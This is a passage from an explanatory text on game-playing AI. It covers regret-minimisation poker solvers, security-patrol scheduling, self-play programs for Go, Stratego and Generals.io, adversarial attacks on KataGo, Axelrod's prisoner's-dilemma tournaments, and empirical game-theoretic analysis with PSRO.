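The argument fails in a general-sum game because the cancellation no longer occurs. Two regret-matching shops would still end up with little regret, but their average strategies need not form a Nash equilibrium. The joint record of their play approaches only a weaker kind of correlated equilibrium.

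### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Regret matching applied directly to poker would need a regret total for every full strategy. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, instead keeps a total for each action at each information set.

A small poker game shows how it works. Two players put one chip each into the pot. The bettor receives a king or a jack with equal chance, and the caller always holds a queen. The bettor may check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet one more chip. After a bet, the caller either folds and gives up the pot, or calls with another chip, and the higher card wins. With a king, the bettor gains 1 chip by checking, 1 by betting if the caller folds, and 2 by betting if the caller calls. With a jack, these results are −1, 1 and −2. The game has three information sets: the bettor with a king,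 the bettor with a jack, and the caller facing a bet, who doesn't know which card the bettor holds.

In each round the program takes these steps:

1. It goes through the tree and works out what each action would earn at each point under the players' current strategies.
2. It weights these results by the probability that chance and the *other* player bring the game to that point. It leaves out the player's own earlier choices, as though the player had been trying to get there, and this is why the method has "counterfactual" in its name.
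3. It adds up the weighted results over all points in the same information set, and calculates the regret for each action.
4. It applies the regret-matching formula separately at each information set.

Suppose each player starts by choosing each action half the time. With a jack, checking earns −1 and betting earns −0.5, since the caller folds half the time. The current mixture earns −0.75, so betting has a regret of 0.25, which the program halves because the bettor receives a jack only half the time. The same calculation favours betting with a king. The caller's information set contains two points, each with a weight of 0.25 (half for the card, half for the bet). Calling loses 2 against the king and wins 2 against the jack, so its weighted total is 0, while folding gives −0.5. Calling therefore gains positive regret.

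In round 2 the bettor always bets and the caller always calls. Bluffing with the jack now loses 2 chips, while checking loses 1. The bettor's total regret for checking rises to 0.375, while its regret for betting is 0.125, so in round 3 it bluffs one time in four. The current strategies keep swinging, as the guard's did, but their averages approach the equilibrium. There, the bettor always bets a king and bluffs with a third of its jacks, and the caller calls two thirds of the time. Three bets in four then come from a king, so the caller loses one chip on average whether it calls or folds.

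In longer games, a player may act several times. At each information set, the program averages the strategies from all rounds, weighting each by how likely the player's own earlier actions were to lead there. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game cannot exceed the sum of its positive regrets at the information sets. So if a program shrinks the regret at every information set, the average strategies in a two-player zero-sum game must approach an equilibrium.

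### Libratus and Pluribus

A faster version called CFR+ sets negative totals to zero, so a player such as the guard above doesn't need nine rounds to recover from an old negative total. In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta used CFR+ to build Cepheus, which plays two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Its play is so close to equilibrium that a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of the big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand.

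When players may bet any amount, the two-player game has around $10^{161}$ decision points, far too many for a table of regrets. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play it. Libratus first ran a form of CFR on a simplified game that grouped similar hands and allowed only some bet sizes. During play, it solved the later part of each hand again in more detail. Solving that part on its own can go wrong for the same reason that backward induction fails in poker, so Libratus required that its new strategy not make entering that part of the game more attractive to the opponent. Overnight, it filled in gaps that its opponents' bets had exposed. In January 2017 it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands.

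Brown and Sandholm followed it in 2019 with Pluribus, a six-player poker program developed with Facebook. Pluribus learned a rough strategy by playing against copies of itself using CFR, then searched ahead during play. Over 10,000 hands at tables with five professionals, it won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

Pluribus played six-player poker with no guarantee that it wouldn't lose on average. The argument that average strategies approach an equilibrium requires two players, where one's gain is the other's loss, so with six players the averages might not approach an equilibrium. Even an exact equilibrium strategy would not have given Pluribus that guarantee.

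A three-player game illustrates the second reason. Each player picks left or right, and anyone who is alone pays 1 to each of the others. All three choosing at random is an equilibrium, and so is all three picking left. If one player chooses at random while the other two always pick left, that player is alone half the time and loses 1 per round on average. All three are playing equilibrium strategies, but the random player's strategy comes from a different equilibrium. In the guard-and-attacker game, combining strategies from different equilibria cannot cause such a loss.

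The evidence that Pluribus plays well is therefore its results against strong players who were looking for weaknesses. Those results are good evidence of how it would do against similar players, but they put no upper bound on how much other opponents might win from it.

Equilibrium solvers typically do not scale to games with many players or very large sets of possible moves (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*). For games such as Stratego, researchers instead use self-play with neural networks, which the next section covers.

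### Algorithms that a language model rewrote

For years researchers improved CFR by hand, adjusting how quickly it forgets old regrets or how it weights the average. Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave this job to AlphaEvolve, the code-rewriting system described in the first section. They started it from CFR+ and let it change three pieces of code: how the program adds up regret, how it turns regret into a strategy, and how it averages. The language model was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Candidates competed on four small games, including versions of poker and liar's dice, and the researchers then tried the winner on fourteen others. (They also evolved policy-space response oracles, which a later section covers.)

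After 1,000 rounds of learning per game, the winning algorithm had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games, in a comparison with seven human-designed versions of CFR. It was also complicated. Li and colleagues removed its parts one at a time and found three that mattered across games:

- It ignores the first 500 rounds when averaging, so early blunders don't count.
- It forgets negative regrets very quickly. Under its rule the guard's deficit of 8 would fall below 1 within three rounds, even without any new evidence in favour of B.
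- It gives extra weight to the most recent regrets, as a guess at what the opponent will do next.

A version with only these three parts had the lowest exploitability on 14 games. Its exploitability was about six times that of the full algorithm on a typical training game, but about a quarter lower on a typical unseen game. Much of the extra code had therefore overfitted to the four training games. People worked out which of the language model's ideas were worth keeping.

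These results call for caution because the algorithms come from a single run of AlphaEvolve, most of the unseen games resemble the training games, and all are small enough for a computer to measure exploitability exactly. The 500-round delay may also suit runs of 1,000 rounds better than longer ones. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that CFR converges, but nobody has proved this for the new algorithms, despite their better measured performance.

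### Committing to a strategy first

So far the players have chosen without seeing each other's strategies. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and responds. Committing first can help the leader a good deal in a general-sum game. In the table below, the leader picks the row, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
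| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at once, the leader picks the top row, which earns 1 more whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and picks left, and the leader gets 2.

Now suppose the leader can commit. If it commits to the bottom row, the follower does better on the right, and the leader gets 3. The leader can earn more by committing to a mixture of the two rows. If it plays the top row with probability $x$, the follower earns $x$ on the left and $1-x$ on the right, so the follower is willing to go right as long as $x \le 0.5$. The leader then earns $4x + 3(1-x) = 3 + x$, which reaches its maximum of 3.5 at $x = 0.5$.

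At exactly 50/50 the follower is indifferent, so the figure of 3.5 assumes it breaks the tie in the leader's favour. Theorists call this solution a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. The assumption matters little, because a leader who plays the top row 49% of the time gives the follower a definite reason to go right and still gets 3.49. The commitment matters much more, because once the follower has gone right, the leader would rather play the top row every time and get 4. A follower that suspects this goes left, and the leader gets only 2.

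Commitment also makes the computation easier. For each follower action, the program solves a linear program to find the leader's best mixture among those that make this action a best response. It then keeps the mixture that is best for the leader. The game above takes two small linear programs. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that the method runs in polynomial time for any two-player table, including general-sum games in which finding a Nash equilibrium may take too long.

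### Security patrols

If an attacker can watch a guard's patrols for weeks, the guard is in much the same position as a leader. ARMOR and PROTECT, the airport and Coast Guard systems from the first section, treat the guard this way. A third system, PAWS, suggests routes for rangers looking for poachers' snares. The computer scientist Milind Tambe led the research behind all three.

The model makes many assumptions about the attacker that may not hold. Li and colleagues mention lone attackers who behave almost arbitrarily and poachers who change their habits with the seasons. PROTECT partly accounts for this by treating better attacks as more likely rather than certain. Someone also has to estimate how much an attacker values each target, and errors in those estimates make the schedule worse.

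The schedules have long been in use, but there is limited evidence that they work in the field. Attacks on airports and ports are so rare that a year without one can't be credited to the patrols. The published evidence for ARMOR and PROTECT comes mostly from simulations, from comparisons showing that the new patrols are harder to predict than the old ones, and from the judgement of security staff, including Coast Guard teams who played the part of attackers. These sources support the claim that a computer randomises better than a person with a spreadsheet, but they don't show how many attacks the patrols prevented.

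Fare dodging is common enough to measure, and Francesco Delle Fave, Tambe and colleagues published one of the few controlled field comparisons of game-theoretic schedules in 2014. Officers on Los Angeles Metro trains caught more fare dodgers with those schedules than with ones that a computer picked uniformly at random and officers could adjust from their own knowledge. But the experiment was short, and fare dodgers are poor substitutes for terrorists who plan for months.

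In tests of wildlife patrols in Uganda and Cambodia, rangers found more snares in areas that the software rated as high-risk. These tests mainly checked the software's predictions of where poachers go. Finding more snares might mean that the patrols deter poachers, or only that rangers are searching in better places. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing poaching levels in parks, or parts of parks, with and without the computed routes.

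## How do programs learn strategy by playing against themselves?

Some games are too large for the tables of regrets described in the last section. Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, has more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. A neural network doesn't need a separate entry for each one, because what it learns from some positions carries over to similar ones. Researchers train such networks by *self-play*, in which the program plays against copies or earlier versions of itself and learns from the results.

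### The self-play loop in chess and Go

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, Go and shogi by self-play, starting from nothing but the rules. KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program, uses much the same procedure, which Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Training then repeats these steps:

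1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, using the network's two outputs to decide which continuations to examine.
2. It adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred.
3. It adjusts the estimate of who will win towards the actual result.

Search usually finds better moves than the network proposes on its own. The network then learns to propose those moves, which gives the next search better moves to start from. After enough rounds of search and training, KataGo's network could compete with top professionals without searching.

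This works because nothing in chess or Go is hidden. The best move depends only on the current position, so the program can search forward from there and ignore lines of play that can no longer happen.

This fails when information is hidden. In the guard-and-attacker game, the attacker hits A 20% of the time in equilibrium. A guard who assumes this rate is fixed will calculate an average loss of 0.8 at either post, so standing at B every day seems as good as any other strategy. But an attacker who notices can then hit A every day and gain 4 each time. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) shows the same problem in a coin-matching game, where a search that fixes its beliefs about the opponent's earlier choices can produce a strategy that is easy to exploit.

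### Learners that chase each other in circles

Suppose a program plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to play paper every time. If the program switches to that, the best response becomes scissors, then rock, then paper again. Each version beats the one before, but the program is cycling through the same three strategies.

Smaller steps alone don't solve the problem. Let $q(a)$ be the average payoff of action $a$ against the current strategy. A *damped* update chooses the new strategy $\pi$ that maximises

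$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \alpha\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;-\; \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{old}}),$$

where $D$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term favours actions that pay well. The second, called *regularisation*, pulls the strategy towards a fixed reference, here one third for each action. The third limits how much the strategy changes at once, so a larger $\beta$ means smaller steps. Starting from the strategy above, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1, the update gives these percentages for rock, paper and scissors:

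| Round | Limited steps, no pull ($\alpha=0$, $\beta=1$) | Limited steps and a pull ($\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 25, 25 | 50, 25, 25 |
| 3 | 32, 53, 15 | 33, 40, 27 |
| 6 | 9, 51, 40 | 30, 35, 35 |
| 9 | 14, 10, 76 | 33, 32, 35 |

Without the pull, the circles widen. With it, the strategy spirals in towards the equilibrium of one third each.

In other games, the pull can distort the strategy. It would move the guard from the correct 80–20 split towards 50–50, so the program has to weaken the pull as training goes on. A weaker pull can steady only smaller steps, so the program should also shrink its steps. In rock-paper-scissors with $\beta = 1$, the strategy stops settling once $\alpha$ falls below about 0.15, and an $\alpha$ of 0.05 needs a $\beta$ of at least 3.3.

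Coordinating the two is the main innovation in the training of Ataraxos, the Stratego program that Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) built and described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. When they relaxed the pull too slowly, the program stayed weak. When they relaxed it too fast, the program improved quickly at first, then lost most of its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. Unlike the regret-based solvers, Ataraxos doesn't need to average its strategies over all of training, which is awkward with neural networks.

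Kubicek and colleagues report proofs that methods of this kind reach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games as the pull fades. Those proofs don't cover everything that happens when a large network learns from a sample of games, so the evidence for Ataraxos comes mainly from its results.

### How Ataraxos plays Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Two pieces reveal their ranks only when one attacks the other. Ataraxos learned the game with three networks:

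- The *setup network* places the 40 pieces, one at a time.
- The *move network* is a policy–value network like KataGo's: it gives a probability for each move and predicts the result.
- The *belief network* learns, from games between copies of the finished program, to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player has seen. Training it is straightforward because the computer has a record of the true pieces.

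To choose a move, Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. It tries each candidate move under these possibilities, uses the move network to play both sides for up to 40 moves, and averages the predicted results. It then makes one more damped update to its move probabilities, for this decision only, and draws its move at random from them. With the settings used for matches, this took about 1.3 seconds.

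Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom another veteran player calls the best ever. Ataraxos won 15 of 20 games over three weeks, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer earned $100 for each win, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Ataraxos later won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

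The networks cost less than $8,000 to train. The same methods also worked in three other games:

- **Barrage Stratego**, a faster version with eight pieces a side. Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three of the world's top four players.
- **Hanabi**, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Ataraxos averaged between 24.4 and 24.9 points out of 25, depending on the number of players, which was better than any earlier program.
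- **Dou dizhu**, a Chinese card game in which one player faces a team of two. Ataraxos beat the two leading programs, but Sokota and colleagues report no matches against people.

### DeepNash and AlphaStar

DeepMind had earlier built DeepNash (2022) to play Stratego, also using regularised self-play. Stratego has about $10^{535}$ possible states, according to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022), and DeepNash played it without deep search. It could weigh capturing a piece against keeping its own piece's identity secret, according to Guinness's *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*. DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on an online platform, but most strong players had already left that site. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it, including Niemeijer.

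Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million to train at 2025 prices. DeepNash learned from about 5.5 billion games, and Ataraxos from about 160 million. The two programs never played each other because, according to DeepMind, DeepNash's code no longer worked.

AlphaStar, which DeepMind built for the video game StarCraft II in 2019, dealt with the circling problem differently. It first learned from human games, then trained in a *league*, a pool of current and past versions of the program, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. A program that has to beat the whole pool can't improve just by countering its latest opponent. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top tier of human players. But running a league takes a lot of computation, and later programs have matched or beaten the best humans at other large games without one.

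### How much comes from learning and how much from search?

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) relied entirely on learning to build an agent for Generals.io, a game in which players raise armies and hunt for each other's base on a mostly hidden map. Each turn lasts half a second. The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors (GPUs), playing only against its current self, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. Because it would almost never find a distant base by chance, the researchers placed the bases close together at first and moved them farther apart as training progressed.

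The agent does no search during a game and ran on a laptop. It finished first in ten consecutive weekly rankings and beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. Straka and colleagues improved the agent further by playing with an average of the network's recent versions instead of the latest one. At the end of training, the average was still 32 Elo points stronger than the latest version. A 100-point Elo lead means scoring about 64%.

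Obscuro relies on search instead. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) introduces the program, which plays Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to. Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with its observations, usually no more than a million, and samples a few hundred. It builds a game tree from these, computes an approximate equilibrium with a fast form of counterfactual regret minimisation, extends the promising branches and repeats until time runs out. Running on consumer hardware, it beat the top-ranked human 16–4.

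Zhang and Sandholm take this as evidence of "the power of search alone", which is a little strong. Obscuro did no self-play training, but it scores positions with the neural network from Stockfish, an engine for ordinary chess. When the researchers replaced that network with a crude count of pieces and visible squares, the full version scored 82% against the weakened one. The weakened version still scored 55% against the previous best program for the game, so both the search and the network mattered. Stockfish's network was available only because Fog of War chess is so close to ordinary chess, which people had worked on for decades.

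Ataraxos has both parts, and search clearly helps it, though less than the learned networks do. Its move network had an Elo rating of 2,095 alone and 2,218 with search, a gap that corresponds to scoring about 67% against the version without search. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the belief network with one based on random play, the rating with search fell to 2,148. When they let the search depart freely from the move network's strategy, the rating fell to 1,733, far below that of the move network alone, because the search had exploited weaknesses in the network's play that other opponents didn't have.

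The Barrage matches also suggest that search improves play. The network without search won its series against Niemeijer by 26 games to 21, with 5 fewer losses than wins and 3 draws. With search, it won a second series by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, even though he had already had 50 games to study its style.

So learning can be enough when turns are too short for much search, and search can compensate for an evaluation that ignores hidden information. But these results come from different games and don't show in general how much of one can replace a given amount of the other.

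### What self-play needs, and where its guarantees stop

Self-play needs a fast, accurate simulator. Ataraxos learned Stratego from 163 million finished games, which would take about 3,000 years to play one after another at ten minutes each. The Generals.io agent trained for 260 billion steps, according to Charles University's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*. Straka and colleagues checked their simulator by replaying 10,000 real games, and it matched every square on every turn. A merger negotiation lacks the exact rules that let programmers simulate Stratego and Generals.io.

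The theory behind damped self-play concerns two-player zero-sum games. In games with more players or partly shared interests, Ataraxos, like Pluribus, has no guarantee. Its dou dizhu results show only that it beats two particular programs. Straka and colleagues' simulator also supports team games and free-for-alls, but they trained their agent only for one-on-one play.

Another problem in cooperative games is that two copies of a program can develop a private code. For example, pointing out a red card might mean "play your newest card". The code works perfectly between the copies but may mean nothing to other players. This is the Hi-lo problem from the first section without an obviously better option, because many codes work equally well as long as both players use the same one.

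In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues paired Hanabi programs that had each been trained separately by the same method. The programs averaged about 24 points with copies of themselves and under 3 with one another. Shuffling the colours during training, so that no signalling convention could depend on a particular colour, considerably improved their play with one another. Ataraxos's Hanabi scores also come from games with copies of itself, so they are weak evidence of how well it would play with a stranger.

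Programs that learn by self-play can struggle even in a two-player game with no hidden information. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from piles, and a short calculation gives the perfect move. But a difference of one object can turn a winning position into a losing one, even though the two look alike. *Impartial Games* (2022), since published in a journal, found that AlphaZero-style programs had increasing difficulty learning Nim as the board grew. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) suggests that more abstract representations or hybrid methods may help.

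### Opponents trained to beat Go programs

A program trained by self-play can be beaten consistently even in Go, which seems the best case for the method. Go has two players with strictly opposed interests and no hidden information, and its programs are far stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, at a setting where KataGo is superhuman. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

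Amateurs can beat the attacker at Go. It trained against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Its first trick made KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo did no search. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained the attacker again.

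The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to prevent the capture. More search made KataGo less vulnerable, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker, so the rock-paper-scissors circle still occurs at a superhuman level. KataGo's self-play evidently hadn't prepared it for these rings, and years of games against strong humans hadn't exposed the weakness. That is a reason for caution about Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent, because a champion looking for flaws over 20 games, or even 256, is a much weaker test than a program trained to find them.

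Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was adding hand-made ring positions to a small share of KataGo's training games, which its developer had already done, and the researchers attacked two of the resulting versions. The second was putting KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained in turn. The third was a new Go program built around a *vision transformer*, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network, which works mostly on local patterns.

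Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on, or made attacking harder. All three failed against new attackers:

| Defence | New attack | Positions the defender searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
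| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Search helps the defender in some of these cases. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' own summary, reports that the first attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games once the defender searched 4,096 positions, but it had needed less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defender.

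Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. A person who understands the danger can handle all of them about equally easily, but the networks learned to defend against only some shapes. The vision transformer's failure suggests that the weakness comes more from self-play training, or deep learning in general, than from one particular network design.

Tseng and colleagues still think a full defence may be possible, because protecting a program from any fixed attack takes little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them, so faster ways to generate varied attacks would help most. They also suggest training against a growing population of strategies, using the regularised learning behind DeepNash, or letting the defender keep learning while under attack.

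## What can simulating many agents show when the game cannot be written down?

The programs in the last section learned from millions of games with exact rules and a definite winner. A town's bread market has neither, but a researcher can still simulate its shops and shoppers with an agent-based model and record the prices that result. How far the simulated prices can be trusted as a forecast depends on how the researcher chose the agents' rules and on what happens to them when those rules change.

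### Building, running and checking an agent-based model

The modeller first decides how the agents differ and gives each one a rule, such as "buy from the cheaper shop if the saving is worth the walk". The modeller also decides what each agent can see and in what order they act. Order can matter a great deal. If two shops reprice at the same moment, each responds to last week's price, but if they take turns, one can respond to the other's cut on the day it happens.

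Most models include some randomness, so a single run proves little. Modellers repeat the simulation hundreds or thousands of times with different random numbers and report how often each result occurs.

Modelers then have to check the simulation. They confirm that the code does what they intended, which is harder than it sounds. They compare both individual behavior and totals with real data, because a model can get the average price right even when its simulated shoppers behave unlike real people. They also vary the doubtful assumptions to see whether the result holds.

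### Axelrod's tournaments

The best-known early example is also one of the simplest, because its agents only play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In 1979 Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for the repeated game. Fourteen did, and he added one that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each. Tit for tat, the simplest of the 14, came first with an average of 504.

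Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, with 63 strategies and games whose length the players did not know. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod credited its success to four traits: it never defects first, it retaliates at once, it forgives, and opponents can easily understand it.

Later researchers have asked how much of this success depended on the other entries. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) re-examined the scores from the first tournament. The top eight programs were never the first to defect, so they scored about 600 against one another, and their order depended largely on their scores against two lower-ranked programs. Tit for tat scored 597 against each of these "kingmakers", while the other seven averaged 343 against one and 277 against the other. If you delete the two kingmakers from the published table and add up the remaining scores,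 tit for tat drops from first to eighth.

The tournament format also affected which program won. Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated this for every possible division. Tit for tat won 11% of these tournaments, and the program that had originally come second won 30%.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving 1970s code running again and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the replays and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Axelrod's result was likely but not certain. They also found that a bug in the program that originally finished second could let a counter carry over from one match to the next. The program came twelfth with the bug fixed, but nobody knows whether the bug affected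 the original result.

When Knight and colleagues added up to four newer strategies to the original 63, tit for tat still won between 61% and 85% of the time. The original field suited it because many entrants had read about its first victory and wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. Players in the replays cooperated in 75% of moves. In a field of 272 strategies, tit for tat finished outside the top 16. Eleven of those 16 had been trained by computer, and the leaders did well partly by exploiting weak opponents. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that tit for tat never won in 50,000 repeats of a tournament with 176 strategies. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* compares 195 strategies over thousands of tournaments and finds none that does well across them.

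Axelrod had also simulated evolution, with high-scoring strategies becoming more common in the next generation. Tit for tat ended up the most common. The game theorist Ken Binmore, reviewing Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, was unimpressed, because tit for tat made up only a little over a sixth of the survivors in a later replication. The economist Bruce Linster had started the process from a different population, the 26 strategies that a machine with at most two internal states can follow. From many different starting mixtures, more than half the final population played the strategy of permanent punishment described in the first section. That strategy never forgives, so success doesn't always require forgiveness.

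Binmore also complained more broadly that if a simulation of this kind settles down at all, it settles on an equilibrium of the game in which the entries are the available strategies. Researchers could therefore often compute the equilibria directly.

### From a tournament to an empirical game

*Empirical game-theoretic analysis* does this for situations that only a simulator can describe. A tournament ranks strategies by their average score against whoever entered, foolish entries included. An empirical game uses the same kind of data to ask which strategies players would keep using if they could switch. The analyst works through these steps:

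1. Choose a few strategies for each player.
2. Simulate every combination of them many times.
3. Enter the average payoffs in a table.
4. Solve the table for an equilibrium.
5. Test other strategies against that equilibrium. If one earns more, add it to the table and repeat.

Wellman and colleagues demonstrate this with three bidders in a series of three auctions. Each bidder offers 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would add to the value of its winnings. That makes 27 combinations, but the bidders are interchangeable, so only ten need simulating. After 10,000 runs of each, the only equilibrium is for everyone to bid 30%.

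Suppose a simulator of the two bread shops produces the season's profits below. The numbers are invented and are in thousands of dollars, with the row shop's profit first. A shop that plays *match* charges the same as its rival at the start of the season and keeps that price. A shop that plays *undercut* charges less than its rival. A shop that plays *punish* matches its rival's price until the rival undercuts it, then cuts its own price sharply.

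| | Match | Undercut | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 10, 10 | 6, 12 | 10, 10 |
| Undercut | 12, 6 | 8, 8 | 9, 7.5 |
| Punish | 10, 10 | 7.5, 9 | 10, 10 |

An analyst who considers only matching and undercutting sees just the four cells at the top left. Undercutting earns a shop 12 instead of 10 if its rival matches, and 8 instead of 6 if its rival undercuts. Both shops therefore undercut, and the analyst reports that a price war is unavoidable.

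With the third strategy in the table, mutual undercutting is still an equilibrium, because a shop that switches to punishing gets 7.5 instead of 8. But mutual punishing is now an equilibrium too. Each shop earns 10, would fall to 9 by undercutting, and would gain nothing by switching to matching. The forecast changed only because the analyst thought of another strategy, since the market is the same and the arithmetic in both tables is correct.

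Which equilibrium the shops reach depends on what they expect. If a shop thinks its rival will punish with probability $x$ and otherwise undercut, punishing earns $7.5 + 2.5x$ and undercutting earns $8 + x$. These are equal at $x = 1/3$, so punishing is worthwhile only if the rival will also punish with probability at least $1/3$. High prices also depend on the threat of punishment, even though no shop carries it out while prices stay high. Plain matching earns just as much as punishing during that time, but if more than a third of shops drift from punishing to matching, undercutting becomes more profitable again.

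The test in step 5 would have missed all this because it looks for strategies that beat the current equilibrium, and punishing does worse than undercutting when the rival undercuts. To find the second equilibrium, the analyst has to include punishing for some other reason, such as having seen real shops do it.

Simulation results also vary by chance, so a few lucky runs could reverse a difference as small as the one between 8 and 7.5. In an experiment on 100 random auction games, Wellman and colleagues found many false equilibria when they ran each combination 100 times, and steadily fewer as the number of runs rose to 1,000. More runs can take a lot of computing time. One simulated supply chain took seven hours per run, and its researchers cut the number of runs they needed by up to half by correcting for luck in customer demand.

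The table also grows quickly. Twenty interchangeable shops with five strategies each have 10,626 distinct combinations. Researchers often approximate such a game with one that has far fewer players, each representing a group. One study of financial markets used four or six players to represent up to 216 traders, and checked that the resulting errors were small.

### Letting a program add the strategies

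*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) automate step 5. DeepMind researchers introduced the method in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The program starts with one policy that acts at random. In each round it solves the current table for a mixture of policies, uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture, and simulates the new policy against the others to fill in its row and column. It can stop when a new policy gains almost nothing.

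The table prevents the circling that the last section described in rock-paper-scissors. Once all three moves are in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No policy can beat that mix, so the program stops.

The program can also train against opponents other than the equilibrium mixture. Training against only the latest policy is ordinary self-play, and training against all earlier policies equally is fictitious play, another old method. The 2017 researchers argued that responses to the equilibrium can be too specialised, and one of their alternatives gives every earlier policy at least a small probability. No method is best in every game, and adding policies can temporarily make the solution worse. In a four-strategy example from Wellman and colleagues, the most a player could gain by abandoning the current solution rises from 3 to 4 to 5 as strategies are added,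 then drops to 0 when the last is added.

PSRO would also miss the second equilibrium in the bread table. If it starts with matching and undercutting, undercutting is the best response to every mixture of the two, so PSRO never adds punishing. Missing an equilibrium would do no harm in a two-player zero-sum game, but here each shop loses 2 out of a possible 10. Wellman and colleagues mention that rewarding the learner for something besides its own payoff can steer the search towards equilibria with particular qualities.

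Language models now help with two parts of the method. Li and colleagues, whose work on regret minimisation is described above, also used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the code that chooses the mixture in PSRO. The evolved code was again elaborate, and a simplified version did better on unfamiliar games.

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write each new policy as a short program instead of training a neural network. The model receives the rules and the current opponents' code, and the system can prompt it to revise a program that loses. In rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws against 43 programs from old competitions, one version of the method finished 160 points ahead on average and lost by 38 to its toughest opponent. Standard PSRO with neural networks finished 109 points behind on average and lost by 423 to its toughest opponent. But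 a language model that simply predicted the opponent's next throw did about as well overall as the best version of the new method. The method's clearer advantage is that people can read the programs to see how they play.

### When the rule-setter learns too

A regulator or platform can also study the effect of changing the rules by building an empirical game for each candidate rule and comparing the equilibria. In the Trading Agent Competition, programs were buying far too many supplies, so researchers tested whether higher storage costs would stop this. Wellman and colleagues report that higher costs reduced the buying, but no reasonable cost stopped the excess.

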